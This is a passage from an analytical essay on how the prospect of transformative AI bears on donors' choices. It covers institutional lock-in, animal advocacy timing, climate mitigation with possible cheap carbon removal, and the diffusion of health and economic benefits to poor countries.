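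All of this requires people to give AI systems reliable goals, which nobody yet knows how to do. Finnveden and colleagues mainly argue that lasting institutions are feasible, and only briefly discuss whether anyone would build them. They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years if it stayed on Earth and was willing to give up growth and new technology.

If lock-in happens, an institution that exists when AI arrives may matter much more than a better one that reformers establish afterwards. MacAskill's reason is "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that can secure ten years in power may use them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure forty. So a small initial advantage can become permanent, and the decisive moment may come well before the technology for permanent control exists. His example is the United States Constitution, which has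 preserved its founders' liberal values, in modified form, for more than two centuries. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders will have shaped the very distant future in a way that a better constitution drafted five years too late could not.

This advantage belongs to institutions that the people in power when transformative AI arrives will use, or whose consent they will need. A national legislature or an arms-control treaty might qualify, but a fisheries board probably wouldn't. Early institutions also have a disadvantage, because people who write rules after seeing advanced AI will know more about what the rules must handle. An early institution should therefore be easy to amend by legitimate means. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could be good for an institution to resist all change except from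 a few approved sources, such as democratic voting and moral reflection.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the transition abolishes a regulator, a 30% chance that it carries on as before, and a 10% chance that governments put it in charge of overseeing AI, where it does ten times as much good. Its expected benefit after arrival is 0.3 plus 1, or 1.3 times what it was, so ℓ is −0.3. A donor should count the regulator's benefit as growing, even though it will probably disappear. But if the 10% chance is instead that a company captures the regulator and uses it to do harm ten times as large as its former benefit, the expected benefit is 0.3 minus 1, or −0.7 times what it was, and ℓ is 1.7. This second possibility deserves particular attention in some poor countries, where AI may strengthen extractive governments. A donor who funds institutions therefore needs to judge whether the rare, large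 effect would be good or bad at least as carefully as they judge the chance of survival.

### Washing out or locking in

Philosophers have long doubted that anyone can plan lasting effects. An action washes out when its effects fade or other events overwrite them, leaving the later world as it would have been without the action. In 1903 G. E. Moore wrote that no one acting rationally would base a choice on forecasts beyond a few centuries. The dispute has revived around longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future.

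Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), distinguishes two ways an action can stop making a difference. If campaigners persuade a parliament to ban a cruel practice, a later parliament may repeal the ban, or the same ban might have passed a few years later without the campaign. In the first case the campaign stops making a difference when the ban is repealed, and in the second, when the ban would have passed anyway.

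If the ban has a 1% chance of being repealed each year, and parliament would have had a 2% chance each year of passing it anyway, the two rates add and the campaign's effect fades at 3% a year. After fifty years there is a 61% chance that the ban has not been repealed, but only a 22% chance that the campaign still makes a difference. Reformers who look only at whether their law is still in force will overestimate what they achieved.

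Fading of this kind acts like a discount rate, and over very long periods even a low rate can be decisive. Tarsney finds a robust case for pursuing effects more than a thousand years away if one simply maximises expected value, but on some plausible assumptions the case depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Schwitzgebel is more pessimistic. He argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that we can't be justified in believing that anything we can do now will have more than a negligible good influence a billion or more years from now. One reason is that the chances of lasting through each period multiply, so an effect with an even chance of fading each century has less than one chance in a thousand of lasting a thousand years. He also thinks we can't justifiably guess whether even a nuclear war would do more harm than good over a billion years.

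MacAskill agrees that history has been in constant flux, but he doesn't think this shows that it will continue to be. A roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles in one slot. Death, conquest and new inventions have kept societies changing, and AI might end all three. People might also choose the values of the AI systems they build, and even fix their own values permanently. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

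The disagreement is therefore about whether the rate at which effects fade will change. At a constant rate, any effect eventually fades away. MacAskill thinks the rate may be very high during the transition and close to zero afterwards. A reform might have a 10% chance of still making a difference after the transition. If its effect then fades at 3% a year, it will last another 3.3 years in expectation (10% of 33). If the effect fades at 0.01% a year, it will last another 1,000 years in expectation (10% of 10,000).

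For someone who gives all future years equal weight, that gap almost entirely determines how investments compare. But most donors and governments discount future years, and at 4% a year the reform's value after arrival is only about 1.7 times as high under the lower rate. They can estimate ℓ for a court or a safety agency without deciding whether anything lasts for a million years.

Even if some values become permanent, a given grant may have no influence on which ones, so the argument for lock-in is stronger as a claim about the world than as advice to a donor. Finnveden and colleagues accept that most people might end up with fairly similar ideas about what is good after thinking for long enough, in which case much of what reformers want to lock in would have happened anyway. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a supporter of the idea lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his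 own case because he had treated it informally, without a detailed technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of that detail, but mainly about whether lock-in is feasible.

The practical proposals are even less developed. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill describes them as potential actions that nobody has vetted deeply. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls his arguments surprisingly robust but says that many of the interventions will probably have no effect. It therefore makes sense to set *g* at zero unless one can describe how the investment would reach the people or machines that hold power when transformative AI arrives.

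### How animal advocates sorted their campaigns

Animal advocates have already tried to sort their work along these lines. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* sets out several strategies, including one for people who think the world after AI arrives is too hard to predict or influence. This strategy counts only the effects a campaign has before AI transforms society and values later effects at roughly zero. That means setting ℓ at 1 for everything, so a campaign's merit depends on how much it achieves in the time left.

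Hazo's forum post *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* compares how quickly different kinds of campaign help animals. New equipment is the fastest. A slaughterhouse can use a better stunning machine as soon as it installs one, and the Shrimp Welfare Project gives stunners directly to shrimp producers. Persuading people to eat less beef takes longer, because American cattle are slaughtered at 18 to 22 months old and farmers have already bred the animals they will send to slaughter over that period. Switching to cage-free eggs can require months or years of construction. Chickens that grow more slowly, and so suffer less, require new great-grandparent, grandparent and parent flocks before the first extra bird reaches a farm. New laws and cultivated meat are among the slowest.

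In reply, a campaigner who works on corporate commitments disputed some of these delays. Breeders have already built up stocks of slower-growing chickens, so expanding supply now takes about one or two years. Companies also tend to phase in their commitments, so some animals benefit well before the deadline. The campaigner added that breed affects the welfare of a chicken raised for meat far more than the method of slaughter does.

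That last point matters because speed adds less value than the ranking suggests. If two campaigns bring equal benefits for equally long, but one starts four years later, the delay reduces its value, apart from ordinary discounting, only by the probability that AI arrives in those four years. This reduction is 18% at a hazard of 5% a year and 38% at 12%. A slower campaign that does twice as much good per year is therefore still the better choice at either rate. The hazard would have to exceed 17% a year for the four-year delay alone to halve a campaign's value.

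Advocates also disagree about whether ℓ is 1. *The future will be weirder than that* argues that no plausible future has both transformative AI and factory farms. If so, a promise to buy cage-free eggs becomes redundant when transformative AI arrives. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* warns that AI might instead serve governments or companies influenced by the farming lobby, and find ways to farm animals more intensively. A rule on the treatment of hens could then matter more than ever, provided that it survived. Neither piece offers strong evidence about which outcome is more likely, so setting ℓ to exactly 1 is overconfident.

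Legal work moves the most in the ranking once ℓ can vary. It ranks low for speed, but by Conrad's argument about cultivated meat, preventing a ban on the meat becomes more valuable if AI makes it cheap. *Animal advocates should respond* discusses a possible European Union ban that could last for decades. A law that sets the size of a cage gains no such value if cages disappear. The post also expresses the least optimism about its own strategy of seeking immediate results, because it makes factory farming less likely to have ended by the time AI arrives. From a longtermist perspective, the post considers ending factory farming by then far more important than reducing suffering over the next few years.

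Few of these arguments have led to firm advice. *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?* covers five types of campaign but doesn't estimate how likely any of the changes are. *On the desperate search for high-stakes action-guidance in TAIxAnimals* recommends making a few marginal changes now and setting tripwires, which are future developments that an organisation agrees in advance to treat as a reason to do more. For a group that campaigns for cage-free eggs, one tripwire might be animal-free eggs becoming cheaper than ordinary ones in any country.

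## Climate mitigation when better technology is expected

A tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air this year prevents a little damage every year for centuries. Cutting emissions is therefore one of the slowest investments, and most of the benefit would come after transformative AI arrives, even if it arrives late. Many people also expect AI to make clean energy cheaper or lead to a cheap way of removing carbon from the air. If they are right, the redundancy version of the argument applies, and governments are paying a high price now for cuts that will soon cost far less.

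### The case for waiting

Clean technology has become cheaper before. *Is There Really A Green Paradox?* (van der Ploeg and Withagen, 2011) cited estimates that solar power cost 50% more than conventional electricity. Solar is now among the cheapest sources of new electricity in much of the world, so a government that put off building solar farms for fifteen years could buy the same cut in emissions for much less. AI might similarly lower the cost of nuclear fusion, or of removing carbon dioxide from the air and storing it.

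A richer world could also pay for carbon removal more easily. If emissions stay near 40 billion tonnes a year for the next 18 years (the median wait at an annual hazard of 3.8%), removing all of this carbon over the following thirty years at $100 a tonne would cost $2.4 trillion a year. That is nearly 2% of world output in 2020, but less than 0.2% of the output of a world ten times richer.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a version of this case in 2024. An interviewer asked whether the world could meet AI's energy needs and still keep pace with climate goals. According to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*, Schmidt answered that the world would miss the goals anyway, "because we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration,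 dismisses climate goals* adds that he did not think the world would meet the goals through conservation.

A month earlier Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs he foresaw. Elsayed-Ali (2025) quotes both men in Project Syndicate and replies that carbon dioxide emissions have risen by 48% at Google and 29% at Microsoft. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, points out that Schmidt has a large stake in companies that build AI. That stake is a good reason to check Schmidt's argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

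Schmidt was arguing against limits on AI, which is a narrower position than telling governments to stop building wind farms. His remark that the world will miss its climate goals anyway gives little support to either position. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) uses a standard estimate in which climate damage rises with the square of warming. The estimated loss is 1.4% of world output at 2°C, 2.2% at 2.5°C, 3.1% at 3°C and 4.2% at 3.5°C. On this estimate, warming from 3°C to 3.5°C does more damage than warming from 2°C to 2.5°C, so a world that has missed its target gains more from the next cut in emissions than one that has met it.

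The solar example has a weakness too. Panels became cheap partly because governments paid for expensive early ones and manufacturers learned by making them. One country can wait for others to do this, but if every country had waited, the price would have fallen much more slowly.

### What later removal could not undo

Warming depends on the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted, so emissions during a delay still contribute to warming after the cuts begin. In the carbon cycle model that Ye and colleagues use, about 22% of each tonne goes into a store that empties over roughly a million years, and another 22% into one that empties over about 400 years. As a rule of thumb, a trillion tonnes adds a little under half a degree. The 720 billion tonnes emitted over 18 years in the example above would add about a third of a degree, and that warming would last until people removed the carbon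 from the air.

Carbon removal would not reverse all the damage done before it began. It could not bring back an extinct species or a harvest that failed in 2040, and an ice sheet that had begun to collapse might keep melting for centuries after the air had cooled. When estimating the benefit of cutting emissions, a donor who expects cheap removal should therefore separate the damage that removal would prevent anyway from the damage that would come too early or last too long for removal to help.

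Removal capacity also has to be built. Taking out 720 billion tonnes over thirty years means removing 24 billion tonnes a year, well over half of what the world now emits. Experience so far is discouraging. *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (McLaren and Markusson, 2020) describes carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide at power stations and factories, as negligible in practice after more than two decades of promises. Much of what did exist was used to push more oil out of old fields. Even if an AI system designed a perfect filter in a week, people would still have to build the plants, power them, find places to store the carbon and persuade someone to pay. Advanced AI might also speed up construction, but that is a further assumption.

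### AI in a climate-economy model

Ye and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to calculate how AI changes the value of cutting emissions. They start from William Nordhaus's DICE model, in which production causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming destroys a share of production. An imaginary planner decides how to divide each year's output among consumption, investment and abatement (cutting emissions).

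The model also includes an AI sector with its own workers and capital. AI raises emissions by speeding up economic growth, and data centres emit more per dollar of capital than the rest of the economy. But AI also helps people use energy better, which cuts total emissions by up to 10% at no cost, and helps them adapt, for example through better flood warnings. At 3°C of warming, unlimited AI would lower the damage from 3.1% of output to 1.8%. In the model, AI achieves half of that effect by 2050.

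The study compares two AI scenarios. Without AI, growth in income per person slows to 1.8% a year. In the first scenario, AI resembles past information technology, and income per person grows by about 2.1% a year in the second half of the century. This scenario is based on published estimates of AI's effect on productivity. In the second, AI resembles an industrial revolution and raises growth to 4.1% a year by 2100. Ye and colleagues had little direct evidence for this scenario, so they chose numbers that multiply growth by about as much as three past industrial revolutions did.

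With little climate policy (a world carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020, rising by 2.5% a year), both kinds of AI make warming worse. Warming in 2100 is 3.4°C without AI, 3.5°C with the milder kind and 4.2°C with the revolutionary kind. Emissions that year are 62, 76 and 111 billion tonnes respectively. In the revolutionary case, computing adds 40 billion tonnes and the larger economy adds 21 billion, while AI's energy savings cut only about 12 billion. To cancel its own effect, revolutionary AI would have to lower the carbon intensity of the whole economy by about 90%.

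The study's most useful result for a donor is the social cost of carbon, which is the total harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, and so the benefit of preventing it, discounted to the year of the emission. The table gives it in 2019 dollars under three policies: the low carbon price just described, the carbon tax that maximises welfare, and a 2°C limit on warming.

| Policy | AI | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | Peak warming this century |
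|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low abatement | None | $84 | $97 | $166 | $492 | 3.4°C |
| Low abatement | Like information technology | $61 | $72 | $126 | $376 | 3.5°C |
| Low abatement | Like an industrial revolution | $105 | $138 | $396 | $4,239 | 4.2°C |
| Optimal tax | None | $69 | $79 | $132 | $356 | 2.6°C |
| Optimal tax | Like information technology | $53 | $61 | $105 | $291 | 2.8°C |
| Optimal tax | Like an industrial revolution | $36 | $46 | $105 | $557 | 3.3°C |
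| 2°C limit | None | $105 | $122 | $222 | $524 | 2.0°C |
| 2°C limit | Like information technology | $98 | $117 | $226 | $521 | 2.0°C |
| 2°C limit | Like an industrial revolution | $171 | $227 | $677 | $481 | 2.0°C |

Under the optimal tax, revolutionary AI roughly halves the value of preventing a tonne of emissions in 2025 but raises it by more than half in 2100. Faster growth raises the discount rate, but it also raises the damage from warming, which destroys a share of output. Ye and colleagues use a time discount rate of 1.1% and set η at 1.35, so growth of 1.8% a year gives a discount rate of 3.5%, and growth of 4.1% gives 6.6%. Subtracting the growth in damage leaves 1.7% at the slower growth rate and 2.5% at the faster. Faster growth therefore makes late-century damage larger in dollars but gives it a lower present value in 2025. By 2100 that damage is no longer distant, so its larger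 size outweighs the higher discount rate. AI-assisted adaptation lowers the near-term value a little further.

Under the optimal tax, a planner who foresees revolutionary AI delays some spending on abatement. The planner spends $0.30 trillion in 2030, about a fifth less than the $0.37 trillion spent without AI. Spending is higher with AI by 2050, at $1.8 trillion compared with $1.4 trillion, and by 2100 it is $95 trillion compared with $11 trillion.

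If governments hold warming to 2°C, expecting revolutionary AI raises the value of preventing a tonne of emissions in 2025 from $105 to $171, because a much larger economy has to fit within the same emissions limit. It also raises the value under a low-abatement policy, from $84 to $105. Of the three policies, low abatement is the closest to what governments do now, which suggests that a donor who expects an AI-driven boom should care more about cutting emissions today.

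But the low-abatement case becomes hard to believe later in the century. Its carbon price would reach only about $43 a tonne in 2100, when each tonne emitted would do $4,239 of harm. People far richer than we are would be rejecting cuts that cost slightly more than $43 a tonne and prevent about a hundred times as much damage. They would surely act before then, and any action would move the value of present cuts back towards the optimal-tax figures.

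They would also have much to protect. Under low abatement, the climate costs of revolutionary AI cancel about a quarter of the gains it brings. Under the 2°C limit, they cancel about 3%, even counting the cost of the extra abatement.

None of these AI effects is large compared with the uncertainty about climate damage. With revolutionary AI and an optimal tax, the 2025 figure is $36 under the standard damage estimate and $19 or $313 under two alternatives. The $313 figure comes from studies in which warming slows economic growth year after year, so the losses accumulate.

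### Adding cheap removal

The study leaves out what Schmidt is betting on, a far more capable AI that makes it cheap to cut or remove carbon. In its model, AI cuts emissions by up to a tenth at no cost, or up to a fifth in one sensitivity test, but further cuts cost as much as they would without AI. The tenth is based partly on an International Energy Agency estimate that explicitly excludes breakthroughs. Growth is also modest. At 4.1% a year, income doubles every 17 years, whereas the 30% growth that Chow and colleagues consider would double it in less than three. The title's claim that AI worsens climate change therefore holds for AI that enlarges the economy without doing much to reduce its emissions.

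A rough estimate of the effect of carbon removal starts from the optimal tax without AI on a tonne emitted in 2025, $69, and treats it as the present value of damage that grows with the economy. Suppose transformative AI has a hazard of 3.8% a year, and someone removes the tonne for $50 as soon as the AI arrives. About $22 of the damage then occurs before arrival, and the removal cost, due at an unknown later date, is worth $26 today. Preventing the emission now therefore saves $48, about 30% less than if removal never became available.

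The arrival date makes almost no difference to this result. Any hazard from 2.1% to 12% a year, the range of the forecasts compared earlier, gives a saving of $47 to $50, because an earlier arrival prevents more damage but also means that removal is paid for sooner. The price of removal matters much more. At $10 a tonne, the saving falls to $27 and varies more with the arrival date, from $16 to $35. Irreversible damage raises the saving. If a fifth of the later damage would continue after the carbon was removed, the saving at a removal price of $50 a tonne would rise from $48 to $57.

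People cite option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until one knows more, to argue both for waiting and for acting. The case for waiting is that someone who builds an expensive clean steelworks today can't get the money back if a better process appears in 2035. But emissions may also be irreversible, since someone who emits a tonne today can't be sure of ever getting it back. In the example, a cut that costs $20 a tonne is worth making whether removal turns out to cost $10 or $50 a tonne or never arrives. A cut that costs $60 a tonne is worth making only if removal never becomes cheap, so there is some reason to wait and find out.

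Paying $60 for an unnecessary emissions cut wastes at most $60, but skipping the cut could cause several hundred dollars of damage if carbon removal doesn't arrive and the higher damage estimates are correct. This is a reason to make some of the cuts that look slightly too expensive on average.

### Oil owners who expect a substitute

The expectation of better technology can raise emissions before the technology exists. An oil owner who expects a cheap substitute wants to sell before the oil loses value. If many owners do this, the price falls and people burn more oil now. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn named this the green paradox.

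In theory, the prospect of a clean-energy breakthrough can make oil extraction much faster. In an example from van der Ploeg's *Breakthrough Renewables and the Green Paradox*, a clean substitute has a 10% chance each year of becoming 80% cheaper, and the interest rate is 4%. A monopoly owner then extracts oil at a rate of 15.5% of the remaining reserve a year, compared with 8% without the prospect of a breakthrough. After ten years with no breakthrough, the owner has sold 79% of the original reserve instead of 55%.

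The same owner also has less reason to look for new oil. Van der Ploeg shows that this effect can outweigh the faster extraction, because undiscovered oil stays in the ground. In that case, faster extraction raises emissions for a while, but total emissions over the long run are lower.

Van der Ploeg and Withagen distinguish a weak green paradox, in which emissions rise now, from a strong one, in which total climate damage rises. In their model, when there is no carbon tax, the prospect of cheaper renewables raises emissions now. The effect on total damage depends mostly on how cheap renewables become. If they stay fairly expensive, oil owners still sell every barrel, but sooner, and damage rises. If they cost less than extracting the last and most difficult barrels, owners leave those in the ground and damage can fall. Damage can also fall if renewables already supply part of the market,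 as they now do.

These models let owners speed up extraction more easily than real companies can. Pumping more oil usually means drilling more wells, and a well takes years to pay for itself. Cairns and Smith, in *The Green Paradox, A Hotelling Cul de Sac*, include large investments that owners cannot undo and find much subtler responses to a rising carbon tax than the simple theory predicts. Kellogg (2024), in *The End of Oil*, considers a world in which demand for oil falls to almost nothing by 2100. Owners who expect this initially invest 2.0% less, before demand has changed. Kellogg finds that over the long run an anticipated decline reduces total oil production by 4.8% more than an unexpected one would, so expecting the end of oil lowers emissions on balance.

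There is also some evidence for the green paradox. *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (2024) looks at the Waxman-Markey bill, a proposal to limit American emissions that Congress debated in 2009 and 2010. On days when the bill's chances rose in a prediction market, the price of oil futures fell, as the theory predicts. But a lower price can lead drivers to burn more oil and companies to drill for less, so we can't tell from the price alone what would have happened to emissions.

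It isn't clear whether expectations about AI would lead oil owners to extract their oil faster or slower. They should extract it sooner if they expect AI to deliver cheap fusion, but hold some back to sell later at a higher price if they expect AI to multiply the demand for energy.

### Promises that delay

Governments can also do less to mitigate climate change when they expect better technology. Researchers call this mitigation deterrence. It can happen without strategic behavior by oil owners, as long as ministers believe, or find it convenient to believe, that a cheaper solution is coming.

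McLaren and Markusson trace the pattern through three decades of climate negotiations. After the Rio summit in 1992, governments placed their hopes in nuclear power, energy efficiency and forests. Around the time of the Kyoto agreement in 1997, the promised technology was carbon capture. By the Copenhagen summit in 2009, modellers had added bioenergy with carbon capture (growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon). Since the Paris agreement in 2015, scenarios that keep warming to 1.5°C have relied even more heavily on carbon removal.

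Computer models included each promised technology as a cheaper way to reach a target. The models minimise total discounted cost, so a carbon removal plant in 2060 comes out much cheaper than closing a coal plant now. Governments that followed such plans cut emissions slowly, and the remaining emissions budget shrank until the targets could not be met without the technology that had at first been optional. In some places the promise also had a direct effect, as companies kept building fossil-fuel power stations partly because these were "ready" for carbon capture equipment that hardly anyone installed.

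McLaren and Markusson don't accuse anyone of bad faith, and they accept that the delay may have been visible only in hindsight. Their history draws mainly on British examples and can't show what governments would have done without the promises. Perhaps they would have cut emissions just as slowly and given a different reason. But it does show that people can expect too much of a technology for decades, even when they model it carefully.

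AI could easily become the next such promise, since it seems to make all the earlier ones more credible. Some reduction in effort would be reasonable. In the removal example above, a government that is sure of getting $50 removal should value present cuts about 30% less. Deterrence does harm when a government discounts present cuts by more than that, for instance by treating removal as free, certain and immediate.

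McLaren and Markusson also expect modellers to turn next to reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. This could cool the planet quickly, and a rich world could easily afford it. But the carbon would remain in the atmosphere, so people would have to keep replacing the particles. If a war or political collapse stopped them after several decades, much of the warming that the particles had masked would return within years.

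### Sorting climate work by payoff date

"Climate work" covers both fast and slow investments, and a donor with short timelines can treat them differently.

| Work | When most of the benefit comes | What capable AI might do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling centres, flood warnings, cleaner air | Within a few years | Very little |
| Cutting methane, which stays in the air for about a decade | Within about two decades | Make some of the later benefit redundant |
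| Sea walls and drains | Over fifty years or more | Little, unless AI makes them much cheaper to build later |
| Cutting carbon dioxide | Over centuries | Reduce the value through cheap removal, or raise it through faster growth |
| Laboratory research on clean energy | After ten to thirty years | Probably make much of it redundant |
| Storage sites, power grids and faster permits | When new technology needs them | Make them more valuable |

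The last two rows differ the most, although both kinds of work prepare for new technology. If AI systems speed up research, they may make the laboratory's work redundant, as with the vaccine project discussed earlier. The same speedup would produce many good designs that couldn't be used until there was somewhere to store the carbon or permission to connect to the grid. Conrad's argument for regulatory work on cultivated meat applies here too.

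Johannes Ackva, who has led climate work at the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge since 2020, thinks short AI timelines are only a mild reason to prefer faster climate work. He was replying to a reader who wondered whether donors should concentrate on disasters that could happen in the next couple of decades. In his example, a donor who sees a 10% chance of AGI by 2032 would place somewhat less value on actions whose effects come mostly in that year. He also doubts that sudden climate disasters deserve much more of the budget, since most known tipping points, such as the loss of an ice sheet, take decades to play out.

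The discount is small in his example. Even if AGI made the benefit in 2032 completely redundant, a 10% chance of that would lower its expected value by only 10%. The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply almost exactly this probability, since a hazard of about 1.7% a year until 2039 adds up to about 10% by 2032. Metaculus's hazard of 12% a year adds up to about 51% by 2032, so the effect is not mild for a donor who trusts that forecast. For benefits in 2050, even the panel's figure is 40%, because its hazard averages 2.1% a year up to then.

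Ackva has a second reason, which matters more for these later benefits. He thinks it is quite unclear how rapid AGI would affect the climate, because it might speed up clean technology or greatly increase energy use. The share lost at arrival, ℓ, could therefore be positive or negative for carbon dioxide cuts, so a donor can't confidently apply a large discount to them, however soon AI arrives. A large discount could still apply to laboratory research, because AI could duplicate its results whether or not it also increased emissions. A climate donor who expects AI soon could therefore move money from slow research to storage and grids, and leave the budget for cheap emission cuts mostly unchanged.

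## Whether the benefits would reach the global poor

AI can make a rural clinic redundant only if AI's inventions reach the clinic's patients. An invention has to pass through several steps before a poor household benefits, and AI would speed up some of these steps far more than others.

### From the laboratory to the household

Before a single-dose vaccine could give people lifelong protection against malaria, scientists would have to discover it, test it on people and get regulators to approve it. Then a manufacturer would have to offer it at a price that someone will pay, health workers would have to take it to villages, and parents would have to accept it.

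AI should help most with discovering drugs. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, a call for proposals from June 2026, describes a future in which AI greatly speeds up reading the literature, choosing drug targets and designing molecules, but laboratory experiments, trials, regulatory review and large-scale manufacturing speed up much less. Someone also has to choose to work on diseases of the poor, such as malaria. Rethink Priorities expects AI drug discovery to keep favouring diseases with paying customers unless funders reward work on others. It estimates that neglected tropical diseases cause about 12% of the world's disease burden and receive less than 1% of research spending.

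Trials might become much shorter. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, because detecting a small benefit takes a huge trial. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He assumes that a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year. That seems too fast for the malaria vaccine, since it would take decades to show directly that protection lasts that long.

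The history of HIV treatment shows how much price matters. Combination therapy began saving lives in rich countries in 1996 and cost more than $10,000 per patient per year. In 2001 an Indian manufacturer offered a generic version for about $350, and rich governments soon began paying for treatment on a large scale. Even so, at the end of 2003 only about 400,000 of the 6 million people in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) who needed the drugs were getting them. AI may make drugs cheaper to produce, but the main obstacles for HIV drugs were patents and a lack of funding.

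Delivery depends on buildings, power and staff. *GenAI for global health* (Stake and Mateen, 2024) reports that less than half of the health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and that fixing this would take nearly $5 billion of investment. AI can plan deliveries and predict outbreaks, but people still have to install refrigerators. Better inventions can also make delivery easier. A one-dose malaria vaccine would require far fewer visits than drugs taken for each infection, and releasing mosquitoes that can't carry malaria would protect people who never see a health worker.

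AI may help least with uptake, the last step. Rethink Priorities says farmers are reluctant to adopt new methods because of mistrust, fear of risk and badly functioning markets, and it expects AI advisers to meet the same resistance. Amodei worries that the people who would gain most from AI might refuse it.

A made-up example shows how much the later steps limit the speedup. Suppose discovery takes 10 years, trials and approval take 8, and reaching most poor households takes another 15. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls from 33 years to 24. If trials and approval also shrink to one year, the total falls to 17, of which 15 are spent reaching most poor households after approval.

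### Amodei's estimate and his doubts

Amodei is more optimistic about those later years. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. Since he expects the discoveries to take five to ten years, many cures would have to spread almost as soon as scientists found them.

He thinks this is possible for several reasons. Effective medicines have generally come into use once they exist, unlike nuclear power or supersonic flight. A centrally planned campaign eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, and AI could probably plan such campaigns better than people do. As an early donor to the charity evaluator GiveWell, he also learned that some health charities achieve far more than others, which suggests a lot of room for improvement.

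He is less confident about incomes. His "dream scenario" is 20% annual economic growth in the developing world, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. But he puts the region's income at $2,000 per person, which would reach only about $5,000 after five years of 20% growth and $12,400 after ten. China's is about $13,000, so reaching it would take about ten years even in the dream scenario, and longer if Africa's population kept growing.

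Amodei's doubts concern people more than technology. Corruption and poverty reinforce each other, governments may not want an AI to run their economies, and automation could make it harder for countries that have not yet industrialised to do so. He expects that those who are behind will not fully catch up, at least in the first few years. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes the earlier *Machines of Loving Grace* as a dream of a civilisation "where the risks had been addressed".

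Amodei also says that spreading the health benefits this quickly would take a huge effort in global health and philanthropy. His estimate of how fast they would spread therefore assumes that donors keep paying for clinics, supply chains and health workers. Donors who stop because of his estimate make it less likely to come true.

### How long earlier technologies took

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* gives lags for three earlier technologies that changed whole economies. The table adds two medical advances and the mobile phone. The milestones differ, so the lags are only roughly comparable.

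| Technology | Milestone | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Reaches lower-income countries | 80 years |
| Electricity | Reaches lower-income countries | 40 years |
| Internet | Reaches lower-income countries | 20 years |
| HIV combination therapy (1996) | More than half of all people with HIV receive it, 2017 | 21 years |
| Hepatitis B vaccine (1981) | 30% of the world's infants receive a full course, 2000 | 19 years |
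| Hepatitis B vaccine (1981) | More than 80% of infants receive a full course, 2015 | 34 years |
| Mobile phone (on sale in 1983) | More than 40 subscriptions per 100 people in sub-Saharan Africa, 2010 | 27 years |

A technology can reach a country long before it reaches most of the people there. Electricity took about 40 years to arrive in lower-income countries, but roughly 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa still live without it, more than 140 years after the first public power stations opened. Rural families may wait several times longer for a new technology than people in their capital city.

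Still, lags have been getting shorter, and there are good reasons to expect this to continue. A new AI service can reach anyone who already has a phone and a connection, whereas electricity required new power lines. HIV programmes have left behind supply chains, generic manufacturers and international buyers that could help supply a new medicine. Stake and Mateen, who work for organisations that design health technology for poor countries, add that a government without old computer systems has none to replace. They also point to small AI models that could run on a health worker's device, without a data centre.

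ChatGPT has spread much faster than the technologies in the table. Middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic within six months of its launch, and the World Bank considers diffusion on this scale unprecedented. But those countries have several times as many people as high-income countries, so use per person was far lower there. A chatbot is also unusually easy to spread, because it doesn't have to be made in a factory, tested in clinical trials or administered by a nurse.

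Even AI software may need adapting before it is useful in poor countries. The World Bank describes a medical tool, trained on data from rich countries, that systematically recommended far too many laboratory tests when doctors used it in Nigeria. Fixing this takes local data and people who can tell when the advice is wrong.

In the forum discussion *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health*, one participant suspects that the industrial revolution lifted more people in low- and middle-income countries out of poverty than any known health programme. Another agrees that technological revolutions reduce poverty overall, but says the gains were slow to arrive. The value of a clinic with forty years of use ahead of it depends more on how soon such gains arrive than on how large they eventually become.

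### Who uses AI now

According to *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), which uses Microsoft's data, about 15% of the world's working-age people used AI in late 2025. The share was 59% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and below average in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the share below 10% in many lower-income economies, but this estimate also relies largely on Microsoft's data, so it does not independently confirm the pattern.

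It is unclear whether the gap is growing. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) cites evidence that it is persistent and widening, although use has risen considerably in LMICs. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) finds that people use AI less in countries whose main languages supply little training data, and attributes this to models performing poorly in those languages. It finds no significant evidence that this gap is widening or narrowing.

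Differences in people's jobs may explain much of the gap in AI use between countries. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) estimates how much of each country's work people could hand over to AI. Across 101 countries, this estimate has a correlation of 0.86 with use of Claude, Anthropic's AI system. Middle-income countries use Claude about as much as their mix of jobs would predict, and low-income countries lag less in use than in how much of their work suits AI. Anthropic's models also rated which work suits AI, so part of the correlation may arise because both measures depend on those models.

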